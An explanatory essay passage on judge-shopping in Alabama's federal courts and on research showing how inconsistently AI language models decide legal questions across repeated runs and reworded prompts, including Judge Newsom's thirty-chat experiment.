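Even if the lawyers wanted to escape Burke, it is still a legal question whether a court can punish them for using a rule that requires no reason. Burke relied on the courts' inherent power to punish bad-faith abuse of their procedures. He also cited a federal statute under which a court's own rules and orders determine how its judges divide the work, and In re BellSouth, a 2003 Eleventh Circuit decision. In that case, a company had hired a lawyer whose presence would force a judge to step aside, and the appeals court let stand an order removing the lawyer.

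At a hearing in June 2024, Burke tested Eagan's reading of Rule 41 with extreme examples. In one, a lawyer keeps drawing the same unwanted judge, and each time dismisses the suit and refiles it with new plaintiffs, until on the twentieth try it is assigned to a better judge. Eagan said she knew of no rule against this but would find it distasteful. Burke asked where between two tries and twenty it became wrong, and she could not say.

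In another of his examples, a lawyer who wants one particular judge in a district of eight files twelve suits with twelve sets of plaintiffs. If each draw is independent and every judge is equally likely, the lawyer has a 1 − (7/8)^12, or about 80 percent, chance of getting that judge at least once. Filing a second dozen if the first twelve miss raises the overall chance to 96 percent. The same arithmetic applies to resampling a chatbot. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama cites lawyers who have done something similar, including one who filed thirteen similar suits and dropped all but one, and others who filed six and dropped five.

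The Alabama lawyers switched once, which is much closer to ordinary litigation tactics than what these lawyers did. American law also lets plaintiffs choose a court for its laws, its juries and even its judges. In 1983 an appeals court called this forum-shopping "as American as the Constitution". Burke accepted that a plaintiff may choose a district because of its judges, but only at the outset, before learning who has the case. This rule is workable, but it leaves a lot of room for shopping. In some federal court divisions a single judge hears nearly all civil cases, so choosing the courthouse means choosing the judge. Reuters' *LBGTQ rights lawyer indicted for lying during Alabama 'judge shopping' inquiry* (2025) describes steering cases to sympathetic judges as widespread among both liberal and conservative litigants.

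Honest judges can disagree, as the asylum figures show, and a lawyer may simply expect one of them to find an argument less convincing. Burke also wrote that judge-shoppers assume judges will betray their oaths, but they need not assume that. His argument from fairness is better because it holds even if judges differ a great deal. Random assignment gives both sides the same chance of a sympathetic judge, and a party who can reject the assigned judge and draw again has a better chance than the opponent.

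The appeal was still pending at last report. *Judge-Shopping Sanctions Order Must Stand, 11th Circ. Told* (Boysen, 2025) covers the Alabama judges' defence of the sanctions, and *Attys Rip Judge-Shopping Sanctions As Bid To 'Rewrite' Rules* (Maher, 2026) covers the reply that two of the lawyers filed in January 2026. Until the Eleventh Circuit rules, it is uncertain whether a single dismissal to avoid a judge is punishable in Alabama's federal courts.

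### Rules that limit a second try

Random assignment limits shopping at the start of a case by keeping parties from exploiting disagreement among judges, though it doesn't make the judges agree. It conflicts with the courts' preference for giving related cases to one judge, which avoids contradictory orders. When two cases with different judges are brought together, at least one leaves its randomly assigned judge. The Ladinsky team complained about this, and the Walker team had tried to use it by marking their suit as related to Thompson's.

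Rule 41 limits a plaintiff's ability to dismiss a suit and refile it to draw a new judge. If a plaintiff has already dismissed a suit based on the same claim, a second dismissal by notice counts as a decision on the merits, so the plaintiff has lost. If half the judges in a court are favourable, a plaintiff has a 50 percent chance of getting one on the first draw and a 75 percent chance with one redraw. With nineteen redraws, success would be almost certain. The rule also allows a court to order a plaintiff who refiles against the same defendant to pay the costs of the abandoned suit. But the limit on dismissals applies only to the same plaintiff and claim. Eagan acknowledged that it does not cover a suit with new plaintiffs, so her theory would have allowed the twenty tries.

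Once a court has given a final judgment, claim preclusion stops the same parties from suing again over the same dispute, even with a better argument. Someone who loses a lawsuit over a garden wall can't sue the neighbour about the wall again in the hope of getting a different judge. Issue preclusion is narrower and applies in later suits about something else. It stops a party from reopening a point that a court has already decided, such as who owned the land, if that point was necessary to the first judgment.

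Preclusion generally does not bind people who took no part in the first case, since they have not had their own chance to argue it. In Taylor v. Sturgell (2008), an aircraft enthusiast had sued the government for documents about an antique plane and lost. His friend then sued for the same documents, using the same lawyer. The Supreme Court held that the friend's shared interest was not enough to bind him, though he would be bound if he was acting as the first man's agent. This rule lets a group with many potential plaintiffs try the same argument several times, while the government may have to win every time to keep its law fully in force.

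A losing party can get a second opinion by appealing, but an appeals court normally considers only the evidence and arguments from the trial, so the party can't return with an improved story. The court decides questions of law afresh but usually accepts the trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. Its decision replaces the earlier one, so the party can't choose between them. Alabama appealed Burke's ruling, and the Eleventh Circuit set his order aside in August 2023. In 2024 it also reversed the driving-licence ruling that had made Thompson so attractive to the Walker team.

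Precedent extends a ruling to people who were not parties to the case. One federal trial judge's decision does not bind the others, so in April 2022 each Alabama judge could have ruled differently on the new law. A published Eleventh Circuit decision binds all the trial judges below it and later three-judge panels of the same court, until the full court or the Supreme Court overrules it. After the Eleventh Circuit's decision in August 2023, other plaintiffs with the same legal argument would have gained little by changing judges within Alabama.

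### Treating like cases alike

Precedent rests on the old principle that like cases should be treated alike, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If two people have the same claim and only one wins, the loser can fairly ask what the difference was, and no one would offer "You had a different judge" as a reason. The principle also makes the law easier to predict and favouritism harder to hide.

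Hart pointed out that the principle is incomplete. Any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so someone must first decide which similarities matter. Two asylum seekers from the same town may differ in religion, and whether that is relevant depends on what they fear and what the law protects. Lawyers who want to avoid a precedent therefore usually argue, sometimes correctly, that their case differs in a way that matters.

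Government agencies have a looser duty. An American court can overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency departs from its earlier position without explanation. The Supreme Court set out the test in FCC v. Fox (2009), after the broadcasting regulator had begun to treat a single swear word on air as a possible violation. An agency must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that the new policy is better. It must explain more fully if the change contradicts its earlier findings of fact or harms people who had relied on the old policy. Courts can enforce this duty more easily against an open change of policy than against inconsistent decisions by two officials who each give plausible reasons and don't mention the other's decision.

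The main philosophical doubt about treating like cases alike is that the earlier decision may have been wrong. Suppose an official wrongly refuses a benefit to Ann, and Ben then applies with an identical claim. Refusing Ben treats them alike, but it wrongs a second person and does nothing for Ann. Larry Alexander, a legal philosopher, argued in 1989 that equality gives no reason to repeat a mistake. If the official can see that the first decision was wrong, it is surely better to pay Ben and reopen Ann's case.

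Defenders of precedent usually answer with reasons other than equality. People plan around settled rules, and Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1932 that in most matters it is more important for the law to be settled than to be right. He made an exception for constitutional questions, because legislatures can correct a court's other mistakes but rarely its constitutional ones. Courts can also overrule a precedent if they say so openly, which limits how long a mistake lasts.

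The doubt also has less force on a contested question, where the second judge may be the one who is mistaken. Suppose a question has a right answer, each judge finds it 70 percent of the time, and 100 identical cases come up. If every judge decides independently, about 70 people get the right result. If the first ruling binds everyone, there is a 70 percent chance that all 100 do and a 30 percent chance that none does. The expected number is 70 either way. Binding everyone to the first ruling ends the gain from judge-shopping, but it doesn't make decisions more accurate on average, and it makes the first ruling far more important. This is a good reason to let a panel set the precedent, since a majority of three such judges deciding independently is right 78 percent of the time.

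### What these rules depend on

Courts can enforce these rules only because they know who the parties are, keep a record and treat the first ruling as binding. Rule 41 and preclusion require identifiable parties because a court must be able to tell whether a plaintiff has sued before. The Alabama lawyers got around the limit on second dismissals by changing the plaintiffs. Preclusion and precedent also require an earlier ruling, and the lawyers withdrew before there was one. These conditions are usually absent when a person privately asks a chatbot the same question again.

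The record exposed the Alabama lawyers. The dockets showed to the minute when each suit reached Burke and when it ended. The new complaint was public, and so was Eagan's statement that her team would refile. But the timing could not prove a motive. Because no written rule plainly prohibited what the lawyers had done, the sanctions for judge-shopping depended on finding bad faith, which took sworn testimony and almost three years. A fixed limit on the number of tries is much easier to enforce, because a court can count dismissals without determining why they were made.

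## AI models deciding court cases repeatedly

In two experiments, language models decided legal cases repeatedly, with results that seem to conflict. In one, leading models often changed sides on an identical question. In the other, a newer model followed the law every time, while human judges did so about half the time. The experiments used different models, but the kinds of question were also very different.

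### Five hundred split appeals

The Colorado records case was one of 500 questions that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme built from decisions of the federal Courts of Appeals, one level below the Supreme Court. Three judges usually hear an appeal. The researchers used only appeals in which one judge had dissented, because two careful opinions that reach opposite results are good evidence of a hard question. They discarded short decisions, which tend to be decided on simple points of procedure, and long ones, which are hard to summarise. They also left out suits based on state law, because state laws sometimes differ.

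OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side, about 665 words in all. It was told to make the two sides equally strong, to give no hint of how the court had ruled, and to change the names, because the original opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data. For each question, the model was told to think step by step and decide which of two parties should prevail.

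The researchers asked each of three models every question 20 times at temperature zero, though rounding and server load can still change an answer at that setting. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 verdicts differed from the others. They also tested o1, but on only 50 of the questions because it was expensive.

| Model | Unstable questions | Share unstable | Agreement with the court |
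|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 of 500 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| o1 | 14 of 50 | 28% | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 of 500 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

With so few questions, the true figure for o1 could be between about 16 and 40 percent. It still seems to have flipped less than GPT-4o, even though it runs at a temperature of 1. If the two models were equally unstable, chance would produce a gap this large only about 4 percent of the time. o1 may have flipped less because it reasons longer before it answers, but the researchers could not test this.

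### What twenty tries can miss

The shares in the table depend on the number of tries as well as on the models. A verdict with a 1 percent chance of appearing on each try has an 82 percent chance (0.99^20) of being missing from all 20. If a model had a 1 percent chance of flipping on each of the 500 questions, 20 tries would show it to be unstable on about 91 of them, and 100 tries on about 317. Claude's 53 is therefore a minimum. It takes about 300 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing such a verdict at least once.

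Someone shopping for an answer cares more about how lopsided the split is. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had a disproportionate number of questions on which only a few of the 20 verdicts differed from the majority. If the rarer verdict has a 5 percent chance, a shopper needs 14 tries for an even chance of getting it. Few people would ask that many times by hand, but a short program could easily do it.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who settled a child-custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's Supreme Court removed him from office. The comparison fits the Colorado case, where the verdicts split almost evenly, but it exaggerates the role of chance in the many questions where 18 or 19 of the 20 verdicts agreed.

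### Each model flips on its own questions

If some questions were simply too close for any model to settle, all three models would tend to flip on the same ones. If instead their flips were unrelated, the expected number of questions on which all three were unstable would be

500 × 0.106 × 0.430 × 0.504 = 11.5

The actual overlap was 24 questions, about twice what chance would produce, so some questions probably are harder for models in general. But that is less than half of the highest possible overlap, which was the 53 questions on which Claude was unstable. The correlations between the models' stability scores ran from 0.12 to 0.18, so one model's score accounts for at most about 3 percent of the variation in another's. The 24 shared questions came from several fields of law. Ten were criminal matters, which make up much of these courts' work, and the rest included employment, bankruptcy,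 immigration and military cases.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is therefore a poor way to find out whether the law is settled. Federal judges had disagreed about all of these cases, yet Claude gave the same verdict 20 times out of 20 on 447 of them. A lawyer who used Claude's consistency as a check would have wrongly concluded that almost nine in ten had a clear answer. Models are inconsistent on mostly different questions, which helps people shopping for a favourable answer, because if one model never changes its verdict on a question, another may.

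### Consistency did not bring agreement with the courts

Claude changed its answer on a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o but agreed with the courts no more often. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that both models did slightly better than chance and Gemini slightly worse, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. That margin is right only if the 10,000 answers from each model are independent. But most of the 20 answers to each question were the same, so each model gave closer to 500 independent results, and the margin is about four points. With that margin, none of the three scores is clearly different from 50 percent.

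Low agreement with the courts does not show that the models were bad at law. One of the three judges dissented in each of these appeals, and the judges had the full record and the lawyers' briefs, while the models had only a five-paragraph summary. The models agreed with one another more than with the courts, perhaps because the summaries made one side look stronger despite the instructions, or perhaps because models with similar training lean the same way.

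The flips do not seem to have been errors, since the legal expert found the analysis sound in every pair of opposite answers. This was one reader's opinion, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme do not give the number of pairs. Still, it suggests that better knowledge of the law would not by itself stop a model from flipping on such questions, because the law supports a reasonable argument for either side.

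### A war-crimes appeal with a likeable defendant

The Chicago research instead reused experiments that other scholars had run on real judges. In these experiments, the law favoured one answer, and the researchers could see who followed it.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had written for 31 federal judges. The appeal was based on a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with precedent. A judge who simply applies the law should respond to the precedent and ignore the defendant's character.

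GPT-4o and law students who had taken part in the same experiment responded more to precedent than to sympathy. The professional judges responded to sympathy and much less to precedent. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, with about eight on each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, describes the effect of sympathy on the judges as marginal.

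The researchers then tried to make GPT-4o rule more like a human by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would decide and telling it to take sympathy into account. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude wrote for Posner and Saran, who then edited it, GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. At least in this case, then, a user could not get a more merciful verdict by telling the model to consider sympathy.

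### The car accident

Posner and Saran's second study, *Silicon Formalism*, used an experiment that tested 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* recounts the case, in which a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in a crash. The two states involved have different laws on damages, and the judge must decide which state's law applies. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. Posner and Saran reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro was also correct every time.

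Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, designed the case and gave each judge 50 minutes to decide it. They created eight versions of the case by setting the lawsuit in either Wyoming or South Dakota, switching the roles of Kansas and Nebraska, and making either the injured passenger or the driver more sympathetic.

Wyoming has a fixed rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota judges use a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which is usually the home state if both people live in the same one. If the crash happened in Kansas and both people live in Nebraska, a Wyoming court should apply Kansas law, and a South Dakota court would normally apply Nebraska law. If the crash happened in Nebraska and both live in Kansas, the answers swap. A model that can apply both tests needs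 only a couple of facts to get every version right.

The judges' score of 52 percent could come from coin-tossing or from fixed habits. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming version and wrong in every South Dakota one, and would score 50 percent. A judge who always awarded full compensation would score the same, because the correct law limits damages in half the versions. Klerman and Spamann found signs of both habits. In their summary, which Lutzi (2023) posted as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman*, they report that judges who should have used the looser standard tended to apply the law of the accident's location instead, and that the judges leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs. In an early draft of *Law Matters–Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2021) had noted that many judges awarded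 full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it. In the terms of the error formula, some of the judges' error was bias, which repeating the question would not reveal.

The study also compares 61 judges who each decided once with one model that decided repeatedly. The judges' figure therefore includes disagreement between different people, while GPT-5's includes only variation across its own runs. A fairer comparison would use 61 differently trained models, or have one judge decide the case many times without remembering the earlier decisions.

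GPT-5's perfect score is also hard to interpret because neither Lawtee Blog nor University of Chicago Law School gives the number of runs. If GPT-5 followed the law in 20 out of 20 runs, its true rate of departing from the law could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 300 such runs, the limit would be 1 percent.

### Newer models or clearer questions?

GPT-5 came out after all the models in the split-appeals test, and the car-accident case has a much clearer answer than a split appeal. Either difference could explain why GPT-5's verdict didn't change. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 20-try test on 2026 models.

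*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) is the closest follow-up. It uses five of the 500 questions, along with ten split decisions from England and Wales and from Ireland, summarised by the same method. Suttle and Lillis varied the quality of the arguments instead of repeating an identical question. Several models of different skill acted as advocates for each side, and other models read both sides' arguments and ruled. Suttle and Lillis expect a competent judge to find the right answer to a straightforward question whatever the advocates argue. A hard question has no right answer, so a good judge should be open to persuasion without simply siding with the better advocate. This matters for answer shopping because a user who gets the same unwelcome verdict every time could write a better argument and try again. Suttle and Lillis cite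 earlier work in which larger models and models that reason before answering were harder to persuade.

*The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (Rizner and Krzus, 2025), a Vanderbilt Law School study, tested five leading AI systems on a question that has divided legal scholars for decades. If a seller has promised goods to one buyer and then gets a much better offer from another, should the seller break the contract when they can fully compensate the first buyer and still come out ahead? Rizner and Krzus collected 158,388 answers to versions of this question. They report that GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent. Telling the models to act as an attorney made some more likely to recommend breach and others less likely.

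Put together, the results for two OpenAI models fill four boxes, though not with matching tests.

| | Law favours one answer | Contested question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Followed precedent in the war-crimes appeal | Flipped on 43% of the split appeals |
| GPT-5 | Followed the law every time in the car-accident case | Always advised breaking the contract |

The GPT-4o row suggests that clearer questions matter, since much the same model behaved very differently in the two tests. But GPT-4o may have changed its verdict now and then in the war-crimes appeal too, because a strong average response to precedent doesn't show how often individual verdicts flipped. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) offers some indirect support from outside the law. It asked a DeepSeek model the same 44 questions about a scientific paper in eight separate sessions. The similarity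 between answers averaged 0.92 for factual questions and 0.55 for questions that asked for a justification, where 1 means identical. These scores measure wording, though, and differently worded justifications can support the same conclusion.

The right-hand column suggests that newer models may also be steadier on contested questions, but the comparison is weaker here. The contract question was a short story that invited one familiar line of economic reasoning, while the split appeals came with strong arguments for each side. Claude 3.5 also shows that an older model can be consistent. The newer models and the difference in questions probably each explain part of the result. A current model would likely flip on fewer than half of the split appeals, but a perfect record on the car accident is no reason to expect a perfect record on those appeals.

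To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to give the same old and new models both sets of questions, with the same number of tries. If clarity explains the difference, GPT-4o should do almost perfectly on the car accident, and the newest models should still change their answers on many of the appeals. If newer models are just more consistent, GPT-4o should change its answers on the accident, and the newest models should not change theirs on either set. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme have published their questions and code, which makes half of this test easy to run, but newer models may have been trained on those questions. Using new split decisions would avoid that problem.

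A finer test could make one case gradually less clear. In the South Dakota version, the passenger might have moved from Nebraska to Kansas a week or a year before the crash, or might divide the year between the two states. The researchers would then look for the point where a model's verdicts begin to vary. If a newer model's verdicts varied over a narrower range of facts than an older one's, the improvement would have to come from the model.

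Users could still shop for answers if each model became more consistent, because models differ from one another. On the contract question, a user who wants permission to break a promise needs to ask GPT-5 only once. The same user would need about 26 tries on average with Claude Opus 4.1, if each try had the same 3.9 percent chance of giving that answer. Other newer models also disagree about contested law. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) had models translate European legal provisions into formal logic and compared the resulting decisions. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans the police from using AI to sort people by race from biometric data, and legal commentators are also divided.

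### Are departures from the rules a strength?

Posner and Saran call GPT a formalist, meaning a judge who applies the legal rules strictly. Legal realists hold that judges also respond to fairness, sympathy and the likely consequences, whatever reasons their written opinions give. Both studies found GPT more formalist than the judges. Posner and Saran lean towards the view that this makes GPT a worse judge.

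Posner and Saran argue that lawmakers write rules in advance and cannot foresee every case. A filing deadline is sensible in general, but someone may miss it and lose their case because a court clerk gave them the wrong date. An experienced judge can notice when a rule would produce a bad result and find a way around it. In a passage that the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton quotes, they conclude that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". They count the variety of judges' philosophies as part of that strength.

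They also argue that GPT-4o must be worse than professional judges because it decided much as the law students did, and few people would want students as judges. This does not quite follow, because judges may be better than students at running a trial or spotting a dishonest witness and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm. To show that the students' formalism was a defect, one would need some reason to think that the judges' rulings in this case were better.

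Much of the dispute depends on the standard used to define good judging. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues that no one can tell whether AI improves judging without an ideal of good judging. Her own ideal, which draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, includes human virtues as well as knowledge of the law. A test that scores judges only on whether they followed the law presupposes the formalist's ideal. *Silicon Formalism* partly agrees, acknowledging that where the law is a loose standard, as in South Dakota, a ruling that the researchers count as an error may be a proper use of the judge's discretion.

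A defender of formalism can reply that the experiments do not show judges departing from the rules for good reasons. In the war-crimes appeal, the judges responded to how likeable the defendant was. That seems a poor reason to treat two defendants differently if they did the same thing, and it favours people who make a good impression. In the car-accident case, Klerman and Spamann found no effect of sympathy. The judges who awarded full compensation may have had the principled objection that limiting damages is unjust. But a legislature had enacted that limit, and if judges disregard it only when they dislike it, an injured passenger's compensation depends on who hears the case.

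Differences in judicial philosophy help the legal system over many years by letting appeals courts compare arguments and correct mistakes. But each litigant gets only one trial judge, and the asylum figures show how much can depend on which one.

Formalism is less useful for contested questions because the rules do not settle the answer. Eric Alston of the University of Wyoming and William Lehr of MIT describe three kinds of case in which judging cannot be reduced to computation (Legal Theory Blog, *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, 2026). In the first, new technology or social change creates facts that the law did not anticipate. In the second, the facts are clear but the standard is too imprecise to show which side of the line they fall on. The Colorado case was of this second kind because it depended on whether the state had restricted more speech than necessary. In the third, judges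 must weigh values that have no common measure.

Alston and Lehr's argument supports using human judgment in such cases, but it does not justify a model giving different verdicts on the same case. A judge who departs from a rule to avoid an injustice would presumably do so again if given the same case the next day. GPT-4o changed sides between runs of the Colorado case even though nothing about the case had changed.

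Posner gives further reasons for keeping human judges. They belong to a hierarchy of courts that responds to political and social pressure, which would be hard to reproduce with machines. Models also learn mainly from written opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision and may leave out the real ones. And a model's legal argument, however plausible, may not be what led to its verdict. That last doubt applies to the opposite answers that the legal expert found sound. It also applies to human judges, as Posner's account of official reasons implies, but lawyers can question a judge in open court and a higher court can demand a better explanation.

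In the lecture, Posner said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Virginia did not tolerate Judge Shull's literal coin toss, but his case shows what Posner values in a human judge, because people knew who had made the decision and how, and a court could hold him responsible for it.

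## A judge who put one question to chatbots thirty times

Some human judges have begun to consult chatbots. The best-documented example is an American armed-robbery appeal in which one judge, Kevin Newsom, asked three chatbots what two words meant and printed every answer.

Joseph Deleon went into a convenience store, handed the cashier $10 for cigarettes, and drew a handgun when the cashier opened the register. The cashier gave him the money and $40 worth of stamps. The robbery took about a minute, and nothing in the record shows that Deleon touched the cashier. The federal Sentencing Guidelines add two levels to the seriousness of a robbery "if any person was physically restrained" to carry it out. The trial judge added them, reasoning that the gun had kept the cashier where he stood, and sentenced Deleon to 135 months. Deleon appealed, arguing that on this reading almost every armed robbery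 would qualify.

Deleon lost because of precedent, and the chatbots' answers did not affect his sentence. The Eleventh Circuit had held in 1994 that a robber physically restrains his victims if he leaves them "no alternative but compliance", as Rosenbaum (2024) explained for the court in *United States of America versus Joseph Deleon*. All three judges on the panel thought that reading was wrong and wanted the full court to reconsider it. Rosenbaum, joined by Judge Abudu, argued from dictionaries that "physically" refers to the body, so fear alone should not count, and Newsom agreed.

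### What varied and what did not

Newsom turned to chatbots because dictionaries define "physically" and "restrained" but not the phrase "physically restrained". Separate definitions sometimes do not explain a phrase. Nobody could work out what "white noise" means from the entries for "white" and "noise", for example. He asked ChatGPT and then Claude, and both gave the sort of definition he expected. When he asked Claude again, the answer was slightly different, which worried him because a printed dictionary does not change within seconds.

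So he ran what he called a "little (and I do mean little) experiment". On August 9, 2024, he asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?" ten times each, opening a new chat every time.

The answers differed in length, layout and choice of examples. Claude's lists of examples varied in length, while Gemini began all ten of its answers with the same sentence. The substance hardly changed. The answers described someone whose movement is limited by another person's body or by something tangible, such as handcuffs, rope or a locked door. None of the thirty gave a threat as an example. One of Newsom's law clerks also tried an OpenAI model at temperature zero, and that answer expressly excluded "psychological tactics".

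Newsom concluded that modest variation was no reason to distrust the models and might even count in their favour. He reasoned that if every speaker of American English were asked what the phrase means, no two would use exactly the same words, but their answers would share a "common core", which he considered the ordinary meaning. A model trained on what people write should vary in a similar way. Wildly different answers would have reduced his confidence. He proposed using chatbots only to supplement dictionaries and other traditional tools.

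### A stable definition is not a stable verdict

Newsom's experiment is honest and easy to check, but he asked the models only for a definition. A prosecutor could accept most of the thirty definitions and still argue that a pointed gun is a device that stops people from moving. As Newsom acknowledged in a footnote, other researchers had asked models to apply a term to the facts and decide the case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did that with models from the same families and generation, and found that their answers flipped on 11 to 50 percent of split appeals. Ten answers per model are also too few to rule out a rarer definition.

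An earlier case shows that a chatbot's definition of a word may not settle whether the word applies to particular facts. In Snell v. United Specialty Insurance (2024), a contractor's insurance policy covered his landscaping work, and he had installed an in-ground trampoline. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing the trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT said yes. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) asked GPT-3.5 the same two questions, and it said the installation was not landscaping.

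The two definitions that preceded these opposite verdicts were much alike. Grimmelmann and colleagues examined the probabilities behind the words and found that small differences in the definition affected the verdict. If the definition ended its list of examples with "other features", the model was three times as likely to count the trampoline as landscaping as to exclude it. If the definition repeated "ordinary meaning", the model tended to exclude the trampoline. Neither phrase has anything to do with trampolines, so variation that looks harmless in a definition can decide the answer to the next question. Newsom's thirty chats in Deleon ended before he asked such a question.

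Another weakness of the comparison with ordinary speakers is that ten answers from one model are less like a poll of ten people than like one person answering the same question ten times. Grimmelmann and colleagues take this objection from Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert. A court could learn about the public from the spread of those answers only if it matched the spread of opinion among real people, which researchers can test.

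### Asking in other words

Asking a model a question thirty times in the same words measures only how much its answers vary from sample to sample. It cannot show whether another reasonable wording would have produced a different answer.

In their trampoline test, Grimmelmann and colleagues ran Newsom's two questions 1,000 times on a version of GPT-3.5, and "yes" came up twice as often as "no". When they replaced the formal request for the "ordinary meaning" of landscaping with "whats landscaping mean?", "no" came up six times as often as "yes". A judge who repeated either version many times would have found a clear majority and felt reassured, even though the other version produced the opposite majority.

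Jonathan Choi tested 2,000 rewordings of each of five legal questions, or 10,000 in all. The questions came from earlier work by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who had tried 20 computer-generated rewordings. According to Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, Choi found that answers depended considerably on wording across different models, training methods and ways of reading the output. With so many rewordings, a few odd phrasings are unlikely to explain the result. But five questions are too few to show how common the problem is across the law, and rewording a question freely can slightly change its meaning, which might justify a different answer.

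Purushothama and colleagues instead tested many questions, 138 short insurance disputes, with only nine wordings of each. In one dispute, an accident damages a satellite navigation device in a man's car, and the policy covers "accessories". Fifteen models had to say whether each loss was covered. One wording offered "yes or no" and another "no or yes". In others, the model had to agree or disagree that the person was covered, or that the person was not covered. Two more offered options A and B in opposite orders. All nine wordings are logically equivalent. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer instead of drawing an answer at random, so random sampling could not change the verdict.

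With 15 models and 138 disputes there were 2,070 combinations. In 2,061 of them, both verdicts appeared somewhere among the nine versions.

That figure makes the models look less consistent than they would in ordinary use. Several versions of the question confuse even people, such as the one that asks whether you disagree that John is not covered. A model may misread the double negative and still judge the insurance consistently. Four of the nine versions produced two thirds of the minority verdicts, but without those four, the verdicts on the other five still agreed in only 33 percent of cases.

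Most of the fifteen models were also small, and several had no training in following instructions. GPT-4, the strongest, did much better, giving the same verdict on at least eight of the nine versions in 68 of the 138 disputes, although it gave the same verdict on all nine in only five disputes. All fifteen models are now old, and they had to answer without reasoning first. Current models probably handle negation far better, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current models change their verdicts. But they do show that repeating a question in a single wording can miss a great deal of instability.

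### Reliable results and results that measure the right thing

A method that gives a lawyer the same answer every time might still be the wrong method. Grimmelmann and colleagues use "reliability gap" for results that change with details that should not matter, and "epistemic gap" for cases where nobody has shown that the results measure what the court wants to know. A survey of one person with improvised questions is unreliable. A large, careful survey that asks cereal buyers how hot the surface of the sun is could be reliable, but it would measure their beliefs about the sun, not its temperature.

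Grimmelmann and colleagues illustrate unreliability with a divorce case. The Famiglios' prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date one of them filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. When Arbel and Hoffman asked an OpenAI model, the probability was 94.72 percent for "second" and 0.68 percent for "first" at the point where its answer had to name the filing. OpenAI later withdrew that model, so Grimmelmann and colleagues used another version, in which "first" was more than twice as likely as "second".

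Even within that version, the preference depended on how the model's own sentence began. If it wrote "the … filing", "first" was twice as likely, but if it wrote "the date of the … filing", "second" was five times as likely. A multiple-choice format was worse, because the model almost always picked option A, whichever filing that was. Newer models were less sensitive to the order but responded to the couple's names. GPT-4 models avoided a direct answer about 80 percent of the time with "Mark" and "Jennie" in one pair of roles, and 50 percent when the names were swapped.

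Calculations that look more scientific can be just as fragile. After Hurricane Katrina, insurers and policyholders disputed whether the word "flood" covered water from man-made failures. Arbel and Hoffman used the lists of numbers with which models represent text to measure how close the policy's wording was to various terms. Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the calculation with the same models and data, but varied the reference point for the measurements and the way of putting them on a common scale. The four combinations gave four different results. One reversed the original finding, one was inconclusive, and one failed Arbel and Hoffman's built-in check for obvious nonsense.

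A court could remove this kind of unreliability with a rule, such as one requiring a particular model, wording and scale. Everyone would then get the same answer, but someone would still have to explain why that combination reveals what the words mean. Three of the fifteen models in the insurance study were perfectly consistent but useless, because they gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

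The obvious way to test whether models capture ordinary meaning is to compare their answers with ordinary people's. Purushothama and colleagues had about 30 human answers for each insurance dispute, from a survey of more than 1,300 people. If Newsom's analogy held closely, a model would give one answer a high probability where people agree, and split its probability about evenly where they are divided. The best match was GPT-4 on the plain yes-or-no question, where its probabilities accounted for 60 percent of the variation in human opinion. With the most favourable cut-off between yes and no, it matched the human majority in 83 percent of disputes, compared with 61 percent for always answering "covered".

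Some of the misses were large. In one dispute, an artist fills a bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, while only 17 percent of people thought she was covered.

Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams made a similar comparison with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. They tried four ways of questioning GPT-3.5, and three gave results significantly different from the survey's, according to Grimmelmann and colleagues.

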